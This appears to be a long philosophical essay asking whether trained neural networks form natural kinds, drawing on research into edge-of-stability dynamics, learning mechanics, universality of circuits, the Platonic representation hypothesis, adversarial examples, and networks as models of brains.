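Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness throughout training and found that it climbed to the limit of $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above it. At first the weights swung more and more widely, as they would in the bowl, and the loss jumped. But the loss continued to fall in the long run, even though it rose at some steps.

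With $\eta$ at 2/200, the sharpness had levelled off near 200. The researchers then cut $\eta$ to 2/300 partway through training, and the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit of 300. They also tried momentum, a variant in which each step carries over a fraction $m$ of the previous one. For a simple bowl, the limit with momentum is provably $(2+2m)/\eta$, and the networks' sharpness rose to that value and levelled off. These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the training settings moved the limit to the calculated value.

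They found the pattern in eleven networks of different designs trained on small photographs, in a transformer trained on text, and in several artificial problems. When they trained one standard image network with steps small enough to avoid the limit, the sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Training this network at any learning rate that kept it stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

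Simon and colleagues describe later work that partly explains this. The swings push the weights towards regions where the loss curves less, which counteracts the rise in sharpness. It is still unclear why sharpness rises in realistic networks, although there are proofs for some simplified ones.

Cohen and colleagues used full-batch gradient descent, which goes through all the training examples before every step. They point out that people almost never train networks this way, so the exact law applies to hardly any of the networks people use. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch for each step. The sharpness then doesn't always settle at a fixed value, and nobody can calculate from the settings where it will end up, though larger learning rates and smaller batches still tend to lower it.

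### The proposal for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see both regularities as early pieces of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network's weights move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces. It would track coarse quantities such as the loss and the sharpness rather than individual weights, and make numerical predictions that experiments could refute.

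They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is coming. The first is that mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. A network without the simple fixed function $\sigma$ in each block learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. The second is that networks become easier to analyse as their width approaches infinity. How one scales the initial weights determines whether such a network's internal representations adapt to the data during training or hardly change. The third consists of simple empirical laws, including the two above.

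The fourth line of evidence is that settings such as the learning rate can carry over between networks of different widths. Engineers used to find these settings by trial and error for every new network. With the right scaling rules, they can find a good learning rate on a narrow transformer and reuse it on a much wider one. The fifth is that different networks often end up alike in both behavior and internal representations. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

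The paper also replies to people who think the project is hopeless or pointless. Some say that decades of effort have produced no theory. The paper answers that successful large networks are recent, that they have given researchers new phenomena to explain, and that other sciences took decades too. It concedes that a full account of language models is a long way off, but expects partial theories to be useful before then. Other sceptics say that only a model's behaviour matters, and the paper replies that several levels of study are necessary. Learning mechanics would be the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability their biology, and the study of capabilities and personality their psychology. Some also suggest that AI systems will soon work all this out for themselves, but the paper argues that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee those systems.

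*Quick paper review*, a response on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the paper makes a better case that there will be some theory than that the theory will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has so far mostly explained things that people already knew. The main exception is the rules for reusing learning rates, which people can also get by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics does not try to find out which algorithm any particular network has learned, so it would not amount to a theory of deep learning as a whole.

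The last point seems right, and the paper largely concedes it. The complaint about usefulness matters less here, because a sceptic who says that explaining networks has only engineering value can hardly also complain that this theory has too little of it. The charge that the theory only explains old results is more serious, because a natural kind should support inferences about cases nobody has examined. Chinchilla and the limit for momentum are both replies to this charge, but they are predictions from regularities, and nobody has derived the scaling formula's exponents from a deeper theory.

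### Do the regularities belong to networks?

Even a reliable regularity might be due to something other than the networks themselves. The formula for the loss could mainly reflect the structure of human language, or the fact that most developers train similar transformers on similar text. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing one part of the training setup at a time.

| Change | Loss formula | Edge of stability |
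|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Constants apply within one family of designs | Appears in many designs, but sharpness rises less in shallow or very wide networks |
| Data | The best ratio of tokens to weights can shift | Appears with photographs, text and artificial data, but sharpness rises less on easy tasks |
| Objective | Similar exponents, but a different best ratio | Appears with two common measures of loss, though with one of them sharpness drops at the end |
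| Learning rule | Exponents may depend on it | Momentum moves the limit as calculated; random batches remove the fixed value |

At least one term in the loss formula comes from the data. $E$ is supposed to measure how unpredictable text is, which would be the same for any network trained on the same tokens. The origin of the exponents is harder to establish. Simon and colleagues report that many researchers trace them to patterns in the data, such as the number of ways examples can vary. But the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the learning rule, and no current theory can reliably predict them for realistic networks. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary by a researcher in the field, says that predicting an exponent would be a very good test of a theory because that one number has to combine everything about the data, the architecture and the training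 algorithm.

There is only limited direct evidence that the best model size depends on the training data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, with Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results recommend 40 billion weights for one collection of web text and 73 billion for another. But the two figures come from different methods, and the 40 billion comes from the fit that later turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu and colleagues cite better evidence that the data matter, a finding that the best number of tokens per weight is lower for higher-quality text.

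Changing the training objective gives a clearer result. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies models that produce text by gradually removing noise from a passage instead of writing one token after another. Their exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best use of a given amount of compute was a correspondingly smaller model trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. This suggests that the exponents don't depend on predicting the next token. However, both types of model learned from text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language from that of gradient descent.

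Shared habits have misled the field before. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that someone with ten times the computation should make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers then trained one large model after another on about 300 billion tokens, a striking uniformity that came from the paper's advice. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing network size and tokens by the same factor (about 3.2 for ten times the computation). They think the results differ partly because the earlier team lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about training and curve fitting can still change the conclusions considerably, and that many papers do not report enough detail for others to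 check.

Habit is unlikely to explain the edge of stability, because the limit moved as expected when experimenters varied the architecture, the task and the learning rate. But the pattern may not have much to do with networks. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function on which gradient descent behaves the same way, and proved why the sharpness settles close to $2/\eta$. Gradient descent does not do this on every function, so the shape of the loss matters, but the pattern evidently does not require anything as complicated as an image network.

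Neither regularity is quite a property of a trained network. An exponent describes how loss changes across a series of networks, so a single network doesn't have one. The edge of stability describes a training run, and the finished weights retain only a certain sharpness from it. The training process may therefore be a better candidate for a natural kind than the trained network. Geologists study sedimentation as well as sandstone, and what they learn about how particles settle applies to many rocks that have little else in common.

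The argument at the start of this section therefore partly succeeds. Networks trained by gradient descent share a few properties that nobody planned and that do not follow from the definition of gradient descent. Engineers choose the learning rate, as Hall chose his current, but they did not choose the relation between learning rate and sharpness. The grouping also does not depend on what the networks are for, so a sceptic cannot dismiss it as a class of tools. But the shared properties are few and mostly concern training. If we know only that gradient descent produced a network, we can say something about how its training went but almost nothing about how it does addition.

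### A short recipe and millions of weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that this imbalance may be permanent. A program of under 100 lines can learn to recognise objects. Students can understand the program, and those who do can build useful variants. The trained network, however, has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know feels able to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

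Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can only meaningfully understand something if they can describe it compactly. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules one writes down, those left out still matter a great deal. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because so much of the necessary knowledge is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle. A network that has learned thousands of such facts has to store them somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily reduce networks trained on a standard set of photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the reduced versions made no sense to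 people.

They also doubt a popular comparison between brains and gases. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past. Each brain cell may be different, and may carry traces of experience from as far back as birth. The same may be true of the units in a trained network, in which case a few summary numbers may not reveal what the network has learned. Summary numbers such as the loss and the sharpness are still useful for learning mechanics, which has a more modest aim.

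A few formulas and five frequencies describe most of what the network that adds by rotating does. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's internal complexity typically falls when it suddenly moves from memorising examples to a general method. The addition network is still compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because they accept that compact descriptions exist where the world is simple, and addition modulo 113 is about as simple as a task can be. They also accept that someone may yet find a compact description of a network trained on photographs.

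A better objection is that one can understand part of a thing without a compact description of the whole. No biologist can give a short description of an entire mouse, but many can explain how its heart works. Similarly, Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers covers a tiny part of the model. Lillicrap and Kording's test for understanding a network is whether one could write its program without training it. That standard is reasonable for the whole network but too strict for its parts.

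They may also overestimate how well people understand the recipe. Even a rule that fits on one line, such as gradient descent, can have consequences that nobody has worked out. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades, and many assumed that it would reduce the loss at every step if each step used all the examples, until Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that it usually does not. The code is also only part of the recipe, because most of what the weights contain comes from the data, which no one can describe in 100 lines. Two networks that learn from similar data have many of the same facts to store, but research on training has not yet established whether they store them in the same way.

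## What separately trained networks have in common inside

A feature or circuit, such as the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, is projectible only if other networks have it too. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that a lot of research depends on whether separately trained networks share their mechanisms. If they do, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it for each new network. If they don't, it makes little sense to spend months on the details of one network, and researchers would do better to build automatic tools that monitor networks more coarsely.

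The idea of a periodic table comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who proposed the universality hypothesis in their essay *Zoom In* (2020), mainly on the basis of networks that classify photographs. They called the hypothesis speculative, and their evidence was a handful of examples, such as curve-detecting units found in several well-known image networks.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks trained on the same task end up with the same features and circuits. The weak form is that their solutions come from a limited family, so someone who has studied a few networks can list what the next one might contain but not predict which of these it will have. The networks that add by rotating fit the weak form, because they all used rotations but at different frequencies.

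Two networks can also be alike at one level but not at another. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four levels: networks can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or contain matching parts.

### One task, several methods

Networks that do modular addition show how far these levels can come apart. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some of them multiply cosines and sines, the "clock" method, while others use the "pizza" method, which nobody had described before. Both methods place each number on a circle, say at angle $\alpha$ for one number and $\beta$ for the other. The pizza method then takes the point midway between them:

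$$\left(\frac{\cos\alpha+\cos\beta}{2},\ \frac{\sin\alpha+\sin\beta}{2}\right)=\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

The direction of this point from the centre gives half the sum of the angles, and doubling that gives the sum. (If the first factor is negative, the point lies in the opposite direction, but the doubling removes the difference.) When the two numbers are almost half a turn apart, the point is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to determine, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore be less confident in some sums than others, depending on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues found that pattern. Small changes to the architecture or the training settings could switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks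 ran several methods at once.

It seems reasonable to count these as two methods, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions about which sums will be hard for a network. One could still describe them as a single method of placing numbers on circles and reading the answer from an angle. This is Craver's worry about mechanisms again, since the count depends on how loosely we describe them.

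*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, extends the question to other tasks, such as working out the result of one reshuffling of five cards followed by another. Mathematicians can represent each reshuffling by a table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined reshuffling. Several essentially different sets of tables work. The networks all appeared to use this method, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights used different sets. Other researchers have since disputed this account of the method. Gurnee and colleagues call the paper's result "mixed evidence", as it supports the weak form of universality but counts against the strong one.

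### Matching parts

Researchers were looking for matching parts across networks before the idea was called universality. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several copies of an image network from different random starting weights, then paired units that responded to the same pictures. Some units had a close match in every copy, and others had none. Often a small group of units in one copy carried the same information as a small group in another, but the two groups divided it differently among their units.

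Gurnee and colleagues did a similar experiment with language models. They used five copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that differed only in random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and recorded the activity of every neuron, or single hidden unit. They matched each neuron to the one in each other copy whose activity rose and fell most closely with its own. They then took the strength of each match and subtracted that of the best match among random mixtures of neurons, to see how much of the agreement belonged to individual neurons.

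In one medium-sized copy, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) had an average correlation with their best matches that exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. In a smaller version of GPT-2, the share was about 4 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. But they had chosen the most favourable conditions they could, with the same architecture and the same data, and networks that differ in more than their seed would presumably have less in common.

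The few neurons that did recur were unusually easy to understand. One becomes active when the previous token contains a comma, another in medical text, and another makes the model less likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050. Some cause an attention head to put its weight on the first position, which in effect switches the head off. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five copies through training and found that such neurons appear early, that over 80 per cent still have matches at the next stage examined, and that deleting them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

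If features are directions among the activations, two networks could have the same feature but spread it over different neurons, much as in Li and colleagues' groups of units. The result therefore doesn't show that 99 per cent of what each copy had learned was unique to it. A better test would find the features in each network and compare them.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from the same language model, changing only the autoencoder's random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). When the autoencoders each learned about 131,000 directions from one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared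 under different seeds. The overlap was greater with an older type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the list as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete inventory of the features the model uses.

This makes universality harder to test in either direction. If two lists of features from a single network share only 30 per cent of their entries, a low match between two networks may be due to the tool. The low overlap also revives the worry about spurious by-products, because Anthropic used a related tool to find the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Swapping the Texas features for California ones showed that those features affect the output, but not that this is the only good way to divide up the network or that a second run of the tool would produce the same division.

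Induction heads are the best case of a recurring circuit in language models, and the evidence for them doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that transformers of many sizes contain them. If a passage mentions Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head locates the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. This requires another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer normally can't do it. In transformers with more layers, induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the loss visibly drops. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer was enough, the drop appeared in one-layer models too. Nobody designed these heads, but researchers can predict that a new transformer will have them.

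### Do networks arrange the world alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, avoid the problem of matching parts by comparing which inputs two networks represent as similar. This even allows them to compare an image network with a language model. They took pictures from Wikipedia, ran them through the image network and ran their captions through the language model. For each picture they listed the ten others whose activations were nearest, and they did the same for its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

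$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs (1,024) and $k$ is the length of each list (10). A score of 1 means the lists always match. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, which is an average of about 0.1 shared items per list.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of image networks, and better image networks were likewise more similar to language models. Among 78 image networks, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they name after Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of something more real. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many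 tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best ones, and training favours simple solutions. If the first is right, experiments that train networks on one small task may understate how alike large models are.

They also prove a result about an idealised world. Suppose that the world is a series of events, and that every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. A network learns to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments. With enough data, the similarity it gives to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, apart from a constant,

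$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together and $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the probabilities of each. If each picture stands for one event and so does each caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, so networks trained on either will end up with the same similarities. Colours provide a real example. Models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them, and so does a model of which colours occur together in photographs.

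Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention how hard it is to express "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture. They report that the highest score for a language model and an image network was about 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours were the same, and they leave open whether that is a lot.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defends a stronger claim about fewer networks. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent a whole text, and different networks' embeddings of the same text normally look unrelated. Jha and colleagues built a translator that converts embeddings between a pair of networks. They trained it on a million passages embedded by one network and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it never received two embeddings of the same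 text. The translator was trained to produce embeddings indistinguishable from real ones, to preserve the distances between texts, and to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other network and back.

For one pair of networks with different architectures, 99 per cent of translated embeddings were closer to the right text's embedding than to any of 8,191 others. Without translation, the figure was zero. The translator could not have matched the embeddings this way if the two networks had arranged texts in unrelated ways.

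But three of the networks were versions of BERT, and for those pairs the untranslated embeddings already matched 99 or 100 per cent of the time, so translation could barely improve the match. The researchers trained the translator on questions and Wikipedia passages. It mostly worked well on tweets, but its accuracy on medical records ranged from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, with the highest figure between two of the versions of BERT. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The shared arrangement seems to be real for ordinary English text but less reliable for specialised text.

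### Other explanations of the agreement

Agreement between networks may be due to lenient measures, similar architectures or shared data, and researchers have spent much of 2026 trying to tell these explanations apart.

Some similarity measures give high scores to networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that scores tend to rise with the number of activations in a layer, because long lists of numbers are more likely to correlate by chance when there are few examples. Scores also rise with the number of layers, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models are wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if the models weren't becoming more alike.

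Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to repeat the whole comparison many times. This shows what score to expect from chance. If only 5 per cent of shuffles reach a threshold $\tau$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $s$ is the original score, and any negative result counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a score of 0.4 shrinks to 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models. For a popular measure that compares all the similarities at once, the correlation between a model's score and its ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on who is near whom, but not on the overall arrangement.

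Others accept the need for a correction but dispute that conclusion. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence on the overall arrangement remains an open question. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the two measures differ in more than scale, since one compares which items are neighbours and the other compares numerical similarities. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. These links depend on the whole arrangement, and stronger models shared more of them, even after the correction. Agreement was much weaker when the shared links also had to be similar in length.

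No measure of similarity is right for every purpose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis has no definite truth value until we specify which differences between representations count. If we ignore too many differences, convergence becomes trivial. For example, if each network represents each item with 4,096 numbers and there are only 1,024 items, a linear transformation can almost always turn one network's numbers exactly into the other's. If we ignore too few, networks of different widths could never count as converging.

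The neighbour measure can also mislead when the collection is small. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on a picture's neighbours because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore added more pictures. For one image network and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With more items to choose from, the image network could match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model could match its caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. The overlap between pictures and text also stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that image networks and language models share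 broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words.

Similar architectures can also produce agreement, and comparing networks before training is a direct way to check. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612, so training made them less alike on this measure. The result is weaker evidence against convergence than it appears, because chance can inflate this measure, and even a random network will tend to represent two passages as similar if they share many words. Still, a high score between two trained transformers isn't evidence that they learned the same thing unless it is compared with the score for untrained ones. An image network and a language model receive different inputs, so shared input can't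 explain their agreement. This makes the modest overlap between them more informative than a much higher score between two language models.

Shared data is the hardest influence to remove. In a 2015 experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used a simple connecting layer to join the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another. One network had been trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places, yet the joined network still worked well. But both collections contain pictures people chose to take. Pictures and captions are not fully independent either, since people mostly photograph and write about the same things. If networks all represent dogs as more like cats than like lorries, that could reflect divisions in the world itself or the ones people impose when they choose what to record.

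Convergence also depends a good deal on how people choose to train the networks. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that networks trained separately on different kinds of data will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if the data depict the same world and the training objective pairs observations of the same states of that world. Predicting the next word doesn't meet the second condition well. A small text network trained with a more suitable objective matched image networks more closely than language models 660 times its size did, even though those models were trained on over 100 times as much text.

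It is also unclear whether the trend is continuing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though better at reasoning, match image networks no better than expected from the older trend, and often worse. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions are partly responsible. With short, noisy captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its match with an image network was 0.26 on one collection and 0.46 on another. With careful descriptions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with the match, which makes sense if what the models share is knowledge of the visible world.

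Herbst and colleagues found that, with good captions, the overlap between separately trained image and text networks was above 0.3. That was higher than for CLIP, a model trained specifically to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 they found for two networks of the same type. Even two good image networks therefore share only about half of each picture's nearest neighbours.

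### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also share patterns that mean nothing to people. If someone adds a faint, carefully calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda, a network may classify it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although people see no change. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Buckner recounts that researchers first expected each one to fool only the network it was made for. Many also fooled other networks, including ones with different architectures and training data, and often into giving the same wrong answer.

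In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a likely reason. They altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A picture that looked to people like a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures. The labels would have taught a person nonsense, but the new network classified about 63 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The faint pattern that made the first network classify a dog as a cat must therefore also occur in normal photographs of cats. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training pictures, the networks trained on them were harder to fool but less accurate.

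So these patterns are projectible, and Buckner connects them with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect future emeralds to be green rather than grue. W. V. Quine suggested that we trust "green" because evolution gave us a sense of similarity that suits the world. He also thought that a mature science would gradually replace this inborn sense with better classifications. Buckner asks whether the patterns that networks find might be among those better classifications. It is a weak objection that people can't see these patterns, because some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking markings on feathers that look plain to us.

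But a pattern can be useful for prediction without belonging to the thing predicted. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the sun is, although the scene itself contained no flare. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering light gave him a visual migraine. The jagged shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call them a feature of the forest. He thinks the patterns in adversarial examples could likewise be by-products of how networks process images, and that debates about them have wrongly assumed they must be either noise or real features.

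Buckner proposes several ways to find out. One is to trace each type of pattern to its cause, as engineers did when they traced the chequered patterns that once spoiled computer-generated images to a particular setting in the network. Another is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern. A third is to alter the pattern and check whether anything else changes. For example, if a pattern in a protein's structure influenced how the protein folds, altering the pattern would change the folding.

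Buckner wants evidence from different methods, and transfer between networks provides strong evidence of this kind only to the extent that the networks differ. Lens flares appear in pictures from many makes of camera because all of them have lenses. Most of the networks that share adversarial examples likewise process images in similar ways and learned by gradient descent. A more convincing test would use a method other than a neural network.

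Intervention isn't decisive either. Stickers can make a network read a stop sign as a yield sign without changing what drivers have to do, but this doesn't show that the patterns the network uses aren't real features of signs. Stripes are a real feature of zebras, even though painting them on a horse doesn't make it a zebra. Buckner allows that some sciences may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds up across many situations. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues meets part of that standard by showing that the patterns occur in ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show whether they come from cats or from the way people photograph cats.

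### Detecting a kind and being one

If the patterns are spurious by-products, we can learn little about cats from them but perhaps a good deal about networks, just as we can learn about lenses from lens flares. Most of the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis bears on whether networks detect natural kinds, which is easily confused with whether networks are natural kinds themselves.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts part of a network as representing a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, but he finds only weak evidence that each one is stored in a single unit. A network that seems to have learned a kind may have learned something else. For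 example, one network told huskies from wolves by whether there was snow in the background.

If every good image network did come to represent the same animal species, that would be some evidence that the species are real divisions in the world, but a sceptic could still regard the networks as tools. Similarly, the fact that mercury and electronic thermometers both track temperature is evidence about temperature, not about what the thermometers have in common inside.

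Networks can also share a mechanism for detecting something human-made. A neuron that detects commas, a human convention, appears in separately trained copies of GPT-2. If that neuron belongs to a natural kind, the reason is that training reliably produces neurons of this type, whether or not commas are a natural kind themselves. Conversely, a clock network and a pizza network compute the same sums by different methods.

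Networks that detect kinds could themselves belong to a kind if the world allowed only one good way to represent it. Any network that learned well enough would then acquire the same representation, and the world would keep the kind's properties together, as Boyd requires. But trained networks would be only some of the kind's members. It would include everything that represents the world well, perhaps even brains, which might make it broader than a defender of the science of networks wants.

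The evidence so far shows only limited similarity between separately trained networks. They represent the same broad categories as similar, a small proportion of their neurons have counterparts in other networks, and small networks use a limited family of methods. A researcher who knew one language model thoroughly could make some safe predictions about the next, but could not describe most of its features in advance. Language models are therefore a poor candidate for a natural kind as far as their detailed contents go. Induction heads are a much better candidate, because researchers have found them in many transformers that share no weights and know a condition under which the heads fail to form.

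## Networks as stand-ins for language, minds and culture

Researchers can study a trained network to understand the network itself or use it as a stand-in for something else. Biologists study fruit flies for both reasons. An entomologist may want to understand the flies, while a geneticist may use them to learn how inheritance works because they breed quickly. Similarly, one researcher might examine an induction head to find out how transformers work, while another might use the network as a stand-in to find out how people notice repetition.

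The sceptic's conclusion fails if networks work as stand-ins, even if every network is a tool and none belongs to a natural kind. A model aircraft in a wind tunnel is a tool, and engineers use it to learn about real aircraft.

They can do so because the model resembles the aircraft in the respect that matters, and because they have a reason to trust the inference from one to the other. At speeds well below that of sound, the way air flows past an object of a given shape depends on a single number, the Reynolds number:

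$$Re = \frac{\rho v L}{\mu}$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ its speed, $L$ the length of the object and $\mu$ the viscosity of the air. A model a tenth as long as the aircraft therefore needs air that is ten times as dense or moves ten times as fast. Physicists can derive this from the equations of flow, so engineers know which similarities between model and aircraft matter.

Nobody has an equivalent of the Reynolds number for networks and brains, or for networks and languages, so researchers have to argue for each inference separately. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, borrows two ideas for this purpose. The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the properties a stand-in is known to share with its target, those it is known to lack, and those not yet known either way, which are the ones worth investigating. Michael Weisberg added that researchers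 must say which parts of the stand-in correspond to which parts of the target, what they are ignoring, and how close the match has to be.

Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, fitted the observations as well as Copernicus's did. A network could likewise predict what people say by steps quite different from theirs, so accurate predictions alone don't show that it produces language the way people do.

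Some conclusions about people require much less similarity between a network and a person than others. If even one system does something without a certain part, that part is not necessary for doing it, however little the system resembles a person. Concluding that people do it the same way as the system requires far more evidence.

### A kind that includes brains

An artificial neuron only adds up some numbers and passes on one number, while a real neuron sends brief electrical pulses through a branching cell full of chemistry. Critics have often concluded from this crudeness that artificial networks can't teach us much about brains. Stinson (2019), in *From Implausible Artificial Neurons to Idealized Cognitive Models*, replies that the implausibility is a form of idealisation, which scientists use routinely. Physicists, for example, ignore friction to understand a pendulum.

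Her positive argument relies on what *Cognitive Mechanisms and Computational Models* (Stinson, 2013) calls generic mechanisms. These are types of mechanism that exist in the world, and every instance of a type shares its causal powers. One of her examples is lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other's activity. Suppose each cell in a row subtracts a fifth of each neighbour's input from its own. If the inputs are 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, the middle four cells output 6, 4, 14 and 12. The bright side of the boundary is twice as strong as the dark side in the input and three and a half times as strong in the output, so the edge stands out more.

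Nerve cells in a horseshoe crab's eye do something like this, and a computer can do it with arithmetic. If the arrangement exaggerates edges on a computer, we can expect it to do so in the crab, because the effect depends on the pattern of suppression and not on what the cells are made of. If artificial networks approximate generic mechanisms in the brain, as Stinson argues, then networks and brains can belong to one kind, much as two thermostats with different parts can on Khalidi's account. We can then draw inferences from one to the other, but only about what the shared mechanism causes, so nobody could learn the chemistry of the crab's eye from the computer.

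The difficulty is showing that a network and a brain share a mechanism, and not only a loose description. Researchers can't establish that the brain belongs to the same kind as the network by studying only the network. Stinson explains what would justify inferences from the network to the brain, but researchers still have to find that justification.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used an image network to create pictures designed to strongly activate particular sites in a monkey's visual cortex. Many of the sites responded more strongly to these pictures than to any of the natural photographs in the study. The network had evidently captured something about what those neurons respond to, although it might have done so without processing images in the same steps as the brain.

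### A workspace inside Claude

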